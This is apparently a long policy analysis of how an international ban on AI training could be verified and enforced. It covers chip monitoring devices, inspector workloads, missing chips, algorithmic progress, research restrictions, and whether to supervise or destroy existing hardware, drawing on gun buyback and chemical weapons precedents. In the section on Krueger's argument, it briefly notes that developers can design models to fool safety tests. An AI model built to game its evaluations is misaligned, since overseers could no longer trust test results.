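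Separate monitoring devices may be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that such a monitor would do less demanding work than an AI chip, so it could be easier to make. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is even more optimistic, estimating about a year for simple measures such as bandwidth limits and perhaps two for stronger security on the chips themselves.

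These timelines start when serious work begins. In 2026 IFP was still recommending that the US government and industry set up a consortium to build test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre, and to run prize competitions. So a government that wanted a ban in 2027 would have to rely on in-person inspections.

### How much would governments reveal?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent "layers" of evidence, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside them (network taps, and sensors that measure things like power). The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. For now, only the last three could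 start with little preparation, and nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, methods will improve quickly, and treaties will have to cover secret military work without exposing it. The paper concludes that, under these assumptions, countries can't verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One scheme would install simple, purpose-built monitoring devices in data centres and connect them to a facility that both sides had inspected. That facility would check the records without revealing their contents.

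Both studies come from research groups that support verification. Their conclusions are compatible, but they differ in scope. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would do about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's upper limit, so a system that met their standard could miss many of the runs that the draft prohibits. Harack and colleagues also consider small data centres, which is one reason they think the work will take years.

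AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies and could read internal messages, code and the logs of every computing job. AI companies already record most of this for their own purposes. To check for hidden projects, officials would compare the chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips they could see, and would also use satellite images and electricity data.

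Whether countries can verify a ban today therefore depends mostly on how much they are willing to show each other. Harack and colleagues conclude that they can't, because they assume states will insist on keeping secrets. AI Frontiers argues that they can, because companies' secrets are already so easy to steal that inspectors would learn little extra. That is plausible for a company whose staff change jobs often and publish their research, but much less so for an intelligence agency. The MIRI draft would allow sensitive sites to have fewer foreign visitors and more automated monitoring, but the automated monitoring isn't ready. Until it is, military data centres would have to accept foreign inspectors, shut down, or remain a gap in the ban.

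### Plan A's count

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal, the United States and China would also find and register existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could track down 98.5% of them. Most are in giant data centres, and officials would use customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others to trace the rest. Owners would register, submit to inspections and ask permission before reselling. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt them at any time. Until that was ready, the governments would rely on cruder kill switches.

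Plan A's 98.5% figure is believable only if China cooperates fully. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is 3.3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, more than twice the 1.5% that Plan A expects to miss. American sales records wouldn't show where those chips are now. Chinese officials could find many of them by ordering companies to declare their hardware, perhaps with an amnesty, because most buyers of smuggled chips broke American rules and had no reason to hide from Beijing. Reaching 98.5% would require finding more than half of the smuggled chips and almost all of the others.

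A small percentage of the stock can be a lot of hardware. At the end of 2025, 1.5% was 300,000 H100-equivalents, and by the end of 2026 it will be about 750,000, more than xAI was using a year earlier. In Plan A's scenario, politicians don't take the idea seriously until 2028 or 2029. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, 1.5% would be about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. How much those chips could do would depend on whether anyone could bring them together.

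### The workload for inspectors

In the long run, there could be about as many AI sites to supervise as the IAEA's 700 or so nuclear facilities. Once owners had moved their small clusters into supervised buildings, inspectors would mostly be responsible for sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents. There were perhaps 600 to 2,200 of these at the end of 2025, which is up to about three times the IAEA's total. The buildings that received the small clusters would add to that number. The number of sites needn't rise as fast as the stock of chips, since the newest data centres are much larger than the old ones.

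Each AI site might need more attention than a nuclear one, because a data centre can start a different job within minutes, whereas uranium stays the same between visits. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. If the 20 million H100-equivalents were all H100s in servers of eight, there would be 2.5 million servers, over a hundred times the number of seals. Inspectors would have to seal whole rooms, or watch the doors and network cables.

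Some other industries already have permanent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is on site. If every AI site above 10,000 H100-equivalents had one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours, 200 sites would need 2,000 inspectors, because covering a post around the clock takes about five people. Covering all sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents would take about 11,000 inspectors, if there are 1,100 such sites, as an exponent of 0.7 implies. At an assumed $300,000 each, including travel and equipment, those 11,000 inspectors would cost $3.3 billion a year. That is eight times the proposed budget of the American export-control agency, but less than 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

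The initial search would be busier. With the same exponent, officials would have to register about 4,600 sites of 100 to 1,000 H100-equivalents between day 10 and day 100, or roughly 50 a day worldwide. If a team spent three days on each site, officials would need about 150 teams, or about 650 with an exponent of 1. Clusters of 16 to 100 would then add between 3,000 and roughly 100,000 sites over the rest of the two years, though most would need only one visit to collect the chips.

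## What unaccounted chips could still do

Inspectors would miss some chips, however thorough the search. How much this matters depends on how many of those chips one developer could connect and how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model, an amount that falls as methods improve.

### Shares and absolute numbers

One objection to searching for old chips is that they will soon make up only a small share of the world's AI computing power. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 will be about 6% of the total by the end of 2028. A government that registered each new chip as it left the factory could ignore the old ones and still have about 94% of the world's AI computing power under supervision. Scher and colleagues note that some proposals leave existing chips out.

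They reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unsupervised chips rather than their share of the world total. Suppose that 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the 2025 stock, went missing. By the end of 2028 they would make up less than 0.06% of the world total, but they could still complete any training run they could have completed in 2025, just as quickly.

The project's small share of computing power would be more reassuring if supervised developers could keep advancing. A secret project with 0.06% of the world's computing power would fall further behind them, and the supervised developers' systems might help governments detect it or defend against what it built. A full ban removes that protection, because supervised developers stand still while the secret project catches up. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders could keep up in every field, and suggest that biological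 weapons may be one where they couldn't. If governments also halted all chip production, there would be no new chips to reduce the secret project's share.

Rival governments would also worry about old chips that nobody was misusing. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so a scheme in which owners volunteer their hardware would reassure neither. The 6% missing from the register in 2028 would still be 20 million H100-equivalents.

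### How fast missing chips could train a model

This estimate again assumes that each H100-equivalent does 10^15 useful operations a second, half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A training run of *F* FLOP on *n* chips then takes *F* ÷ (*n* × 10^15) seconds. With 200,000 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, takes about 83 minutes. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, takes about 29 days.

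| Missing share of the 2025 stock | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 83 minutes | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 14 hours | 9.5 months |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 6 days | 8 years |
| 0.001% | 200 | 58 days | 79 years |
| 0.00016% | 32 | 1 year | 495 years |

Thirty-two chips, less than two millionths of the world's stock, could exceed the draft's ceiling in a year. Inspectors have no realistic chance of ruling out every such run, because they would have to account for more than 99.9998% of the world's AI hardware.

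But a model can exceed the ceiling and still be far from dangerous. Dozens of existing models already exceed it, and anyone can download many of them. With mid-2025 methods, someone who ran 32 hidden chips for a year would get a model no better than one they could download for free.

If training a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a hidden developer could do it in a year with about 16,000 chips, or 0.08% of the 2025 stock. If it takes ten times as much compute, the developer needs 160,000 chips, or 0.8%. If a ban must cover nearly all hardware, "nearly all" could therefore mean 99% or 99.9998%, depending on how much compute a dangerous model takes, which nobody knows.

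### Why scattered chips fall short

These times assume that the missing chips are in one cluster, never break down, and belong to someone with the electricity, data and engineers to use them. They also assume efficient 8-bit training. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, training takes two and a half times as long, so the 83 minutes become about three and a half hours, the 29 days become 72, and the 32-chip cluster would need 80 chips.

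The assumption of a single cluster matters most. At 1.1 kilowatts each, 200,000 H100-equivalents draw about 220 megawatts, enough to make the site visible in commercial satellite images. Inspectors would probably find a cluster like that on the first day. They would more likely miss small groups of chips, which might belong to universities that never registered old servers or companies that bought smuggled hardware. If the missing 1% were in 200 clusters of 1,000, each cluster would need almost 16 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on its own.

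Roughly 50,000 Nvidia chips are missing from the sites of one cloud company, Megaspeed. If they were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could complete the same run in just under four months.

Owners of small clusters could also try to train one model together over the internet, but their chips would spend much of the time waiting to exchange updates. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that both leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods, though decentralised runs are still tiny compared with frontier ones.

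Even if the distance between sites didn't slow the computation, completing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 1,000 sites of 16 chips each. Somebody would have to recruit or equip them all without any participant revealing the project. A state might manage this, but a group of hobbyists almost certainly couldn't.

The MIRI draft tries to make training on unaccounted chips harder still. It counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work on a task together, and it limits the memory at an undeclared site to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and training usually takes several times more memory than storing the model. A site within the limit could therefore store such a model but probably couldn't train it in the usual way.

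Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, governments could permit only smaller clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the problem to intelligence agencies. He expects that competent violators might avoid detection by internet providers.

### How better methods shrink the cluster

The calculations so far use fixed amounts of FLOP, but what a FLOP can achieve keeps rising. The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which starts from a formula for a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text:

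*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represent better methods by letting each parameter and each piece of data count for more over time. After *t* years, they multiply *N* by e^(*ut*) and *D* by e^(*vt*), with *u* and *v* estimated from past models. Training FLOP are roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the FLOP needed for a given loss fall by a factor of e^(*u*+*v*) a year, which they estimate to be about three.

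After three years at that rate, each FLOP would be 27 times as useful. Training a model as capable as 10^24 FLOP would have produced at the start would then take about 1.2 chips (32 ÷ 27) instead of 32. Hidden chips would also break down, but far too slowly to offset this. If 9% failed each year, a hidden cluster's effective capacity would still grow 2.7-fold a year.

Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the FLOP required by a factor of 7.2, which equals almost two years of ordinary progress.

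Threefold a year is the low end of the published estimates, which Barnett says go up to sixtyfold. The table shows how long it would take to reach three milestones at different constant rates of progress from 2025. A "2025 frontier model" is one as capable as the best model that could be trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

| Yearly gain | One chip can do the work of the 32-chip cluster | A run of 10^24 FLOP can produce a 2025 frontier model | 16 chips can produce one in a year |
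|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.2 years | 5.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 10 months | 18 months | 20 months |

The draft's limits would keep frontier capability out of small clusters for about six years if training efficiency improves threefold a year, but for only about a year and a half if it improves sixtyfold. Article V gives governments the first 120 days of that shorter period to find and consolidate the clusters.

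### Do small clusters benefit as much?

People with only a few chips may gain much less from better methods than frontier developers do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of the publicly known methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At threefold a year, the total would have been 729-fold.

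The difference is partly due to scale. Patel and Han point out that many model improvements mainly made very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a general pattern in which many innovations do little for small runs, or even make them worse, but become valuable as runs grow. A hidden developer with 16 chips would miss much of that benefit. If the number of chips needed fell 1.9-fold a year, it would take about five and a half years before a single chip could do the work of the 32-chip cluster.

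This is encouraging for a ban, but 10^19 FLOP is only a hundred-thousandth of the draft's ceiling, and one H100 could do that much computation in under three hours. Patel and Han also suspect that better data matters less for large models, so their result may not hold for runs near the ceiling.

### The jump in 2026

The most recent evidence is from November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR, covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which they had not seen in training. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until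 February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Algorithmic progress didn't necessarily speed up sevenfold, because loss also falls when a developer trains a larger model on more data, and a graph of loss against release dates can't separate the two causes. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of research appeared at once. If so, the average since 2022, roughly 0.05 a year, is a better guide than either slope. That average is still about twice the old rate.

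The measurements may also be imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how its models split up text partway through the series. He doubts that the jump is an artefact but can't rule it out. He also notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

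Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point about using loss to set limits on AI. He explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

This matters for a ban because post-training starts from a model that already exists, and many are free to download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared freely downloadable reasoning models whose pretraining was equally good. Later models were still better, and they improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result holds more widely, about half of the progress would continue even under a perfect cap on pretraining. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit on post-training, but 16 hidden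 chips could reach that limit in about ten weeks.

So an estimate of threefold a year is probably too low for the frontier as a whole and too high for someone with a few chips and public methods. A government planning a ban would want an estimate for someone in that second position, but there is much less evidence for one.

### Gaming computers

If methods kept improving threefold a year, the permitted size of an undeclared cluster would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three years. Officials would then have to start monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure this is possible, and they consider it morally undesirable.

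Consumer hardware is still far too slow for frontier training. If a good gaming card is a fifth as fast as an H100, an illustrative figure, it would take about 80,000 of them to match a 2025 frontier run in a year. If research cut the computation needed threefold each year, one card could do it after about ten years; at tenfold, it would take about five. The card's limited memory would probably delay this further. But the draft agreement is meant to last for decades if necessary, so if the ban left research alone, enforcers would eventually have to control hardware in people's homes or give up on controlling hardware.

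### Why MIRI would restrict research

Tighter limits on hardware would delay progress only slightly. Halving the permitted cluster from 16 chips to 8 would offset less than eight months of research progress at threefold a year, and inspectors would have many more sites to find. Slowing the research would have a much larger effect. If governments could reduce the yearly gain from threefold to 1.2-fold, it would take 19 years, instead of just over three, before one chip could do what the 32-chip cluster can do now.

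Scher and colleagues therefore add limits on research to the limits on chips. They do so partly because of steady progress, but also because a single invention as important as the transformer could undermine the agreement with little warning, and an approach to AI other than today's deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start.

Their draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The ban would include methods for selecting and generating training data, which is sensible because Patel and Han traced much of the gain to data. Developers could use only approved methods in declared training runs, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of illicit research.

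Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests hundreds or low thousands, though it says a cautious estimate could be much higher because the world has tens of millions of software engineers. It also suggests paying researchers to work on something else, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. It predicts that most researchers would obey the law anyway, and that the rest would make slower progress without funding or colleagues.

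### Objections to limits on research

Belrose's objection that enforcing a pause could lead to tyranny applies especially to research limits, because they are the part of a ban that most directly restricts people. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They would limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly and sharing control between countries. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave it in the hands of fewer than a dozen people. That argument has little force for anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon.

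*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours building the capacity to slow AI down, but warns that international restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian states, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Restraint could also create an "overhang", a build-up of potential progress that arrives all at once when restrictions end. Effective limits on research would reduce this risk, since fewer new methods would be waiting to be used. But if the limits only drove research into secret, methods would still accumulate and the public would know less about them.

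Researchers need chips for their experiments, so supervising chips could partly replace research limits for methods that only work at large scale. But research limits would still be needed because small experiments can also produce important improvements. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, half the number that the draft leaves undeclared, participants developed a training technique called Muon. Developers later used it in large Chinese models, including Kimi K2. By April 2026, the contest's organisers had also credited AI agents with four recent improvements.

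AI agents also make limits on research harder to enforce. Interviews and travel records can help track a few thousand people, but they reveal little about software that does research on its own. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate their work. Even before then, researchers could move to uncooperative countries, and governments that refused to open military data centres might also refuse to open classified research programmes.

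### Changes that governments can't undo

In *The Closing Window* (June 2026), MIRI researcher Barnett lists fifteen developments that would prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they all wanted to. Barnett also judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches that need much less computing; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can sustain itself without people |
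| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; training across distant sites; failed limits on research; social dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; weak deterrence |

Hardware is in the middle of the table. Officials could still search for chips that have spread to thousands of owners, though Barnett warns that very wide spread might be irreversible in practice. Chips in a few hidden facilities would be easier to recover, given enough political support. But nobody can make people forget a better algorithm, and each improvement makes every missing chip more useful.

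Barnett treats the training of a dangerous model as a turning point even if its developer never releases it. His definition of "dangerous" includes models that could substantially speed up AI research, or that someone could modify to do so. A trained model is stored as a file of parameters, called weights, which takes up about a terabyte for the largest downloadable models. During training, many copies of the weights exist on different machines, and developers save more along the way. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it would have no way to prove that to a rival government.

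Scattered chips are much more useful for running a model than for training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 without declaring them. The missing 200,000 chips in the earlier example could form 12,500 clusters of 16, and each could run a full copy of a model that size without connecting to the others. If those copies could do AI research, they might find better methods, but testing them at large scale would still take a large cluster.

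Once such a model was in circulation, a ban would have to reach very small clusters, so the premise that it must cover nearly all hardware would be almost literally true. Before then, a ban could still work even if inspectors missed many small clusters, as long as nobody could combine them.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. But this argument applies equally well at any date, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on starting earlier. Most of his recommendations are fairly cheap, though. He would have governments record where existing chips are, limit exports of chipmaking equipment, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and pay for research on monitoring. He also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. That would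 leave fewer owners to search for later, but universities and start-ups would depend even more on a few large cloud companies.

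## Supervising existing chips or destroying them

David Krueger thinks the most far-reaching ban, one that destroys existing chips, would also be the easiest to enforce, because governments would only have to destroy the chips once. If the chips stayed in use, inspectors would have to supervise them for decades.

### Krueger's case for destruction

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, Krueger imagines an agreement between the United States and China that permits some AI work. The simplest rule would let existing models run and forbid further training. Krueger considers this a form of stopping, but he isn't sure it goes far enough, because people can make a model more powerful without training it, by giving it better tools or having it do AI research. Inspectors could try to restrict what users ask for, but a user could probably split a forbidden task into several innocent-looking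 requests.

Permitting new models would be harder still, because the governments would have to agree on how to test them. No existing set of tests can show that an AI system won't "go rogue". Developers can design models to fool particular tests, and each government would prefer tests that favour its own country's models.

Krueger accepts that chips can go missing under any ban, but thinks the problem is worse while factories keep making more. If the United States lost a shipment, China would have to trust that the chips really were lost. He fears that a dispute over missing chips could quickly escalate to war.

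He also worries about how fast a state could act if it left the agreement with its chips still working. Training a more powerful model might take months, but modifying an existing one might take days, and using one in a forbidden way could take seconds. If the chips and the factories no longer existed, other governments would probably have years to negotiate.

Krueger sets political difficulty aside to establish what governments should do before asking how to persuade them. In the comments on *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, a reader objected that breaking an agreement is a political choice too. Krueger replied that one can imagine governments adopting any policy, but not everyone then obeying it. This is a reasonable way to study enforcement on its own. But as the reader pointed out, supervision could be harder to enforce and still be the better policy if its other advantages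 matter more.

### How long a breakout would take

Other governments can stop an open violation only if they notice it and respond before the violator finishes. If noticing takes a time *D*, responding takes *R*, and the breakout time is *B*, they need

*D* + *R* < *B*.

The table gives rough breakout times for a state that wants to train a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as the largest run of 2025. The first two rows assume that the state has a million H100-equivalents, each doing 10^15 useful operations per second. China probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. The third row is a guess, and the last combines Krueger's estimate with MIRI's.

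| What the state still has | Rough breakout time |
|---|---|
| Working chips in data centres | 2 months |
| The same chips, switched off in storage | 3 to 5 months |
| No chips, but factories it could restart | About a year |
| No chips and no factories | Several years to more than a decade |

If governments need six months to negotiate or apply pressure, they would be too late in the first two cases even if inspectors reported the violation on the day it began. With a breakout time of ten years, inspectors could visit once a year and governments would still have plenty of time to respond. Destroying chips therefore makes enforcement easier mainly by giving inspectors and diplomats more time.

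Most of that benefit comes from dismantling the factories. In a year, about 16,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run as large as the largest of 2025. In late 2026, the world's factories make that many in roughly five hours, and Huawei's suppliers alone make that many in about a week. A government that destroyed every chip but left the factories intact would gain months rather than years.

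Some of the production lines that make AI chips can also make phone chips. If governments kept those lines open for phones, a state could switch the ones it controlled back to AI chips. To get a breakout time of many years, governments would probably have to give up the newest phone processors as well, or watch the remaining factories permanently. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger says that consumers would lose little except AI if the world reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently.

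### What destruction would not solve

Officials would have to find the chips before destroying them, so the search would be much the same as under supervision, with the same gaps in sales records and satellite images. Owners would also have more reason to hide their hardware. A university that declares a cluster under the MIRI draft can keep using it, but under Krueger's plan it would lose the cluster and get only money.

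Hidden chips would be more valuable to a cheating state once its rivals had destroyed theirs. A state that secretly kept 200,000 H100-equivalents would have the most powerful AI hardware in the world, and no other state could match it for years. If chips were supervised instead, its rivals would still have millions of them and could restart their own training, which might deter cheating but could also set off a race. Krueger's argument is therefore strongest for open violations, where the violator has to rebuild from nothing, and weakest for a secret stockpile.

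Delay would make destruction less effective too. Krueger expects some chips to escape any programme and to become more dangerous as downloadable models improve. Governments could compensate by also destroying older and less powerful hardware, but he says this gets harder the further back they go.

### MIRI's reasons for keeping the chips

Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider the objection that their agreement is too risky because it leaves AI chips intact. They concede that if governments decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, and others could then intervene much more easily. They still chose supervision as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept, and they admit that it may not be the best compromise.

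The main reason given for supervising existing chips instead of destroying them is to preserve the safe uses of AI that the draft agreement permits. Keeping the chips would also let the leading governments offer access to AI infrastructure, one of the benefits that might persuade reluctant countries to join. Under the draft, only member states may own or operate AI chips that could be dangerous without supervision.

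Supervision is also easier to reverse. The draft's restrictions are meant to end once researchers have built up a record, over years, of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI, and once other conditions are met. If the factories had been destroyed, the world might then have to wait another decade for hardware production to resume. That delay would be a safeguard if a reckless government came to power, but a serious drawback if researchers solved the problem sooner than expected.

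Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification, together with governments willing to enforce the rules, would stop a rogue state even if its breakout time were short. But their plan depends on governments being ready to act within weeks, because verification can only reveal a violation, not slow down a state that breaks the agreement openly. Krueger's plan requires more determination from governments at the beginning, when they decide to destroy the hardware, but lets them respond more slowly in any later crisis.

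### Treaties, regulation and safety testing

David Manheim, the policy researcher who doubted the value of chip production policy, largely agrees with Krueger about stopping AI but rejects the contrast between stopping it and regulating it. In *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements* (Manheim, 2026), he argues that treaties and regulations address different risks. Countries can handle fraud, discrimination and liability through their own laws, and a treaty on these subjects would be unwieldy. But no country can end an international race by regulating only its own companies.

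According to Manheim, the approaches also depend on each other. Research supplies definitions and ways to measure AI systems, regulation forces companies to use them, and treaties give rival countries a reason not to defect. Treaties in other fields rely on a mixture of national and international oversight, and a ban on chips would too. Even under Krueger's plan, national officials would have to license factories, audit sales records and compensate owners, so a government with no experience of regulating chips would be poorly prepared to destroy them.

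Krueger answered that he hadn't meant to set the two against each other. He thinks countries will probably have to stop the race before they can adopt any regulation that slows AI significantly, and that they could then regulate according to their own values without worrying about falling behind. He also revised his essay. In an early version, one of the positions he listed as coherent was that countries cannot regulate AI internationally "in any substantive way". The later version narrows this claim to regulation that appreciably slows AI in key areas such as industry and the military.

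Other critics would require safety testing instead of a stop. In a comment on Manheim's essay, Ron Bodkin proposes that governments require a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. A single jurisdiction such as California could start with the largest developers, and other countries could adopt the rule later. The standard would rise as models became more dangerous, and a developer that didn't meet it could not release its model or, eventually, train it. Bodkin expects this to make companies invest in safety. He also doubts that limits on hardware would work, because he thinks the MIRI draft still has no way to catch decentralised training, even though it applies to as few as 16 H100-equivalents.

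A similar comment on Krueger's essay argues that a pause would leave AI development to rogue actors and secret projects, while testing would keep it with companies that governments can see. It adds that the United States and China are more likely to agree on safety standards than to stop making advanced chips, because neither would benefit from unsafe AI.

At first, safety cases would need much less enforcement than either kind of ban, because regulators would deal with a handful of developers instead of thousands of chip owners. More enforcement would be needed if models started to fail, since, as Krueger points out, the purpose of a safety test is presumably to stop a developer whose system doesn't pass. If no developer could produce a convincing safety case, governments would have to prevent everyone, including developers abroad, from training such models, which would require finding and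 controlling chips. Mandatory testing could therefore delay large-scale enforcement, or avoid it if safe AI turns out to be achievable, but the stock of chips would keep growing in the meantime.

### The cost over time

In the first two years, officials would do much of the same work under either plan, because they would have to find the chips before supervising or destroying them. Destroying the chips would be easier than finding them. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were all in servers of eight, officials could destroy them all in two years by scrapping about 3,400 servers a day.

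The two plans differ more in later years. Under the earlier assumptions, employing 11,000 inspectors to supervise existing chips would cost about $100 billion over 30 years. If the chips were destroyed, officials would mainly have to watch for new factories and hidden chips. Krueger accepts that they might also have to track former chip workers to make sure nobody was rebuilding the industry in secret.

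But compensation could make destruction far more expensive than supervision. A TPUv7 costs Google about $5,000 per H100-equivalent, while buyers have paid $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100. At an assumed average of $10,000 to $20,000, compensating owners for the 50 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026 would cost $500 billion to $1 trillion. Even $500 billion would be enough to pay those inspectors for 150 years. Governments would also have to compensate chipmakers for their factories and lost business, unless they confiscated the factories without payment.

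Supervision has large costs outside the inspectors' budget, including secure monitoring equipment and the profits companies lose when they can't train new models. Even counting these, destruction saves inspectors' time more than it saves money.

The premium that Krueger would pay for unaccounted chips is a small part of the total cost. If 1% of the 50 million were missing and governments paid $60,000 per H100-equivalent, twice the price of an H100, recovering them all would cost $30 billion.

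### Past attempts to remove a stock

Governments have faced similar choices over weapons. The table compares a programme that bought banned guns, a law that froze the supply of new ones, and a treaty that required states to destroy the weapons they had.

| Case | Quantity | Public cost | Time taken | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's gun buyback, 1996–97 | About 640,000 guns surrendered | A$365 million | 12 months | 40% to 80% of banned guns |
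| US machine-gun freeze, 1986 | None collected; about 175,000 left in private hands | No compensation | Immediate, and still in force | Owners could keep registered guns |
| Chemical weapons treaty, from 1997 | About 72,000 tonnes destroyed | Roughly $40 billion in the US alone | 26 years | All declared stocks |

### Australia's gun buyback

In April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), the buyback collected about 1,750 guns a day for a year. The scheme paid owners A$304 million and spent another A$61 million on administration and publicity. The total was about A$570 a gun, excluding compensation for dealers' lost business. A temporary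 increase in a health levy funded the buyback.

Nobody knew how many banned guns there had been, so the share that owners surrendered is uncertain. Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*, report that police in Tasmania put it at 90%, while in New South Wales and Queensland, where gun owners had more political influence, it may have been only 50%. In Victoria, about a fifth of the banned guns surrendered had never been registered, which suggests that an amnesty with payment could also bring in some smuggled chips.

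A ban on AI chips could not work if chip owners as a whole complied only at the rate Australian gun owners did. Even at 80% compliance, 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be missing. But gun owners are a poor guide to how Amazon or Google would behave, since a large company can't easily hide a data centre and has a lot to lose by trying. The comparison fits small holders better. Clusters of 100 to 1,000 H100-equivalents contained perhaps 1.3 million in total at the end of 2025. If their owners complied at Australian rates, between 260,000 and 780,000 would remain outside control, scattered among many sites.

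New chips could also replace destroyed ones much faster than imports could have replaced the guns. The buyback removed about a fifth of the guns in Australia, equal to more than eleven years of imports at the average rate from 1988 to 1997. The stock of AI chips has been growing 2.6-fold a year. If governments destroyed a fifth of it and let sales continue at that pace, new chips would replace the loss in less than three months. A chip buyback would therefore achieve very little without a halt to production.

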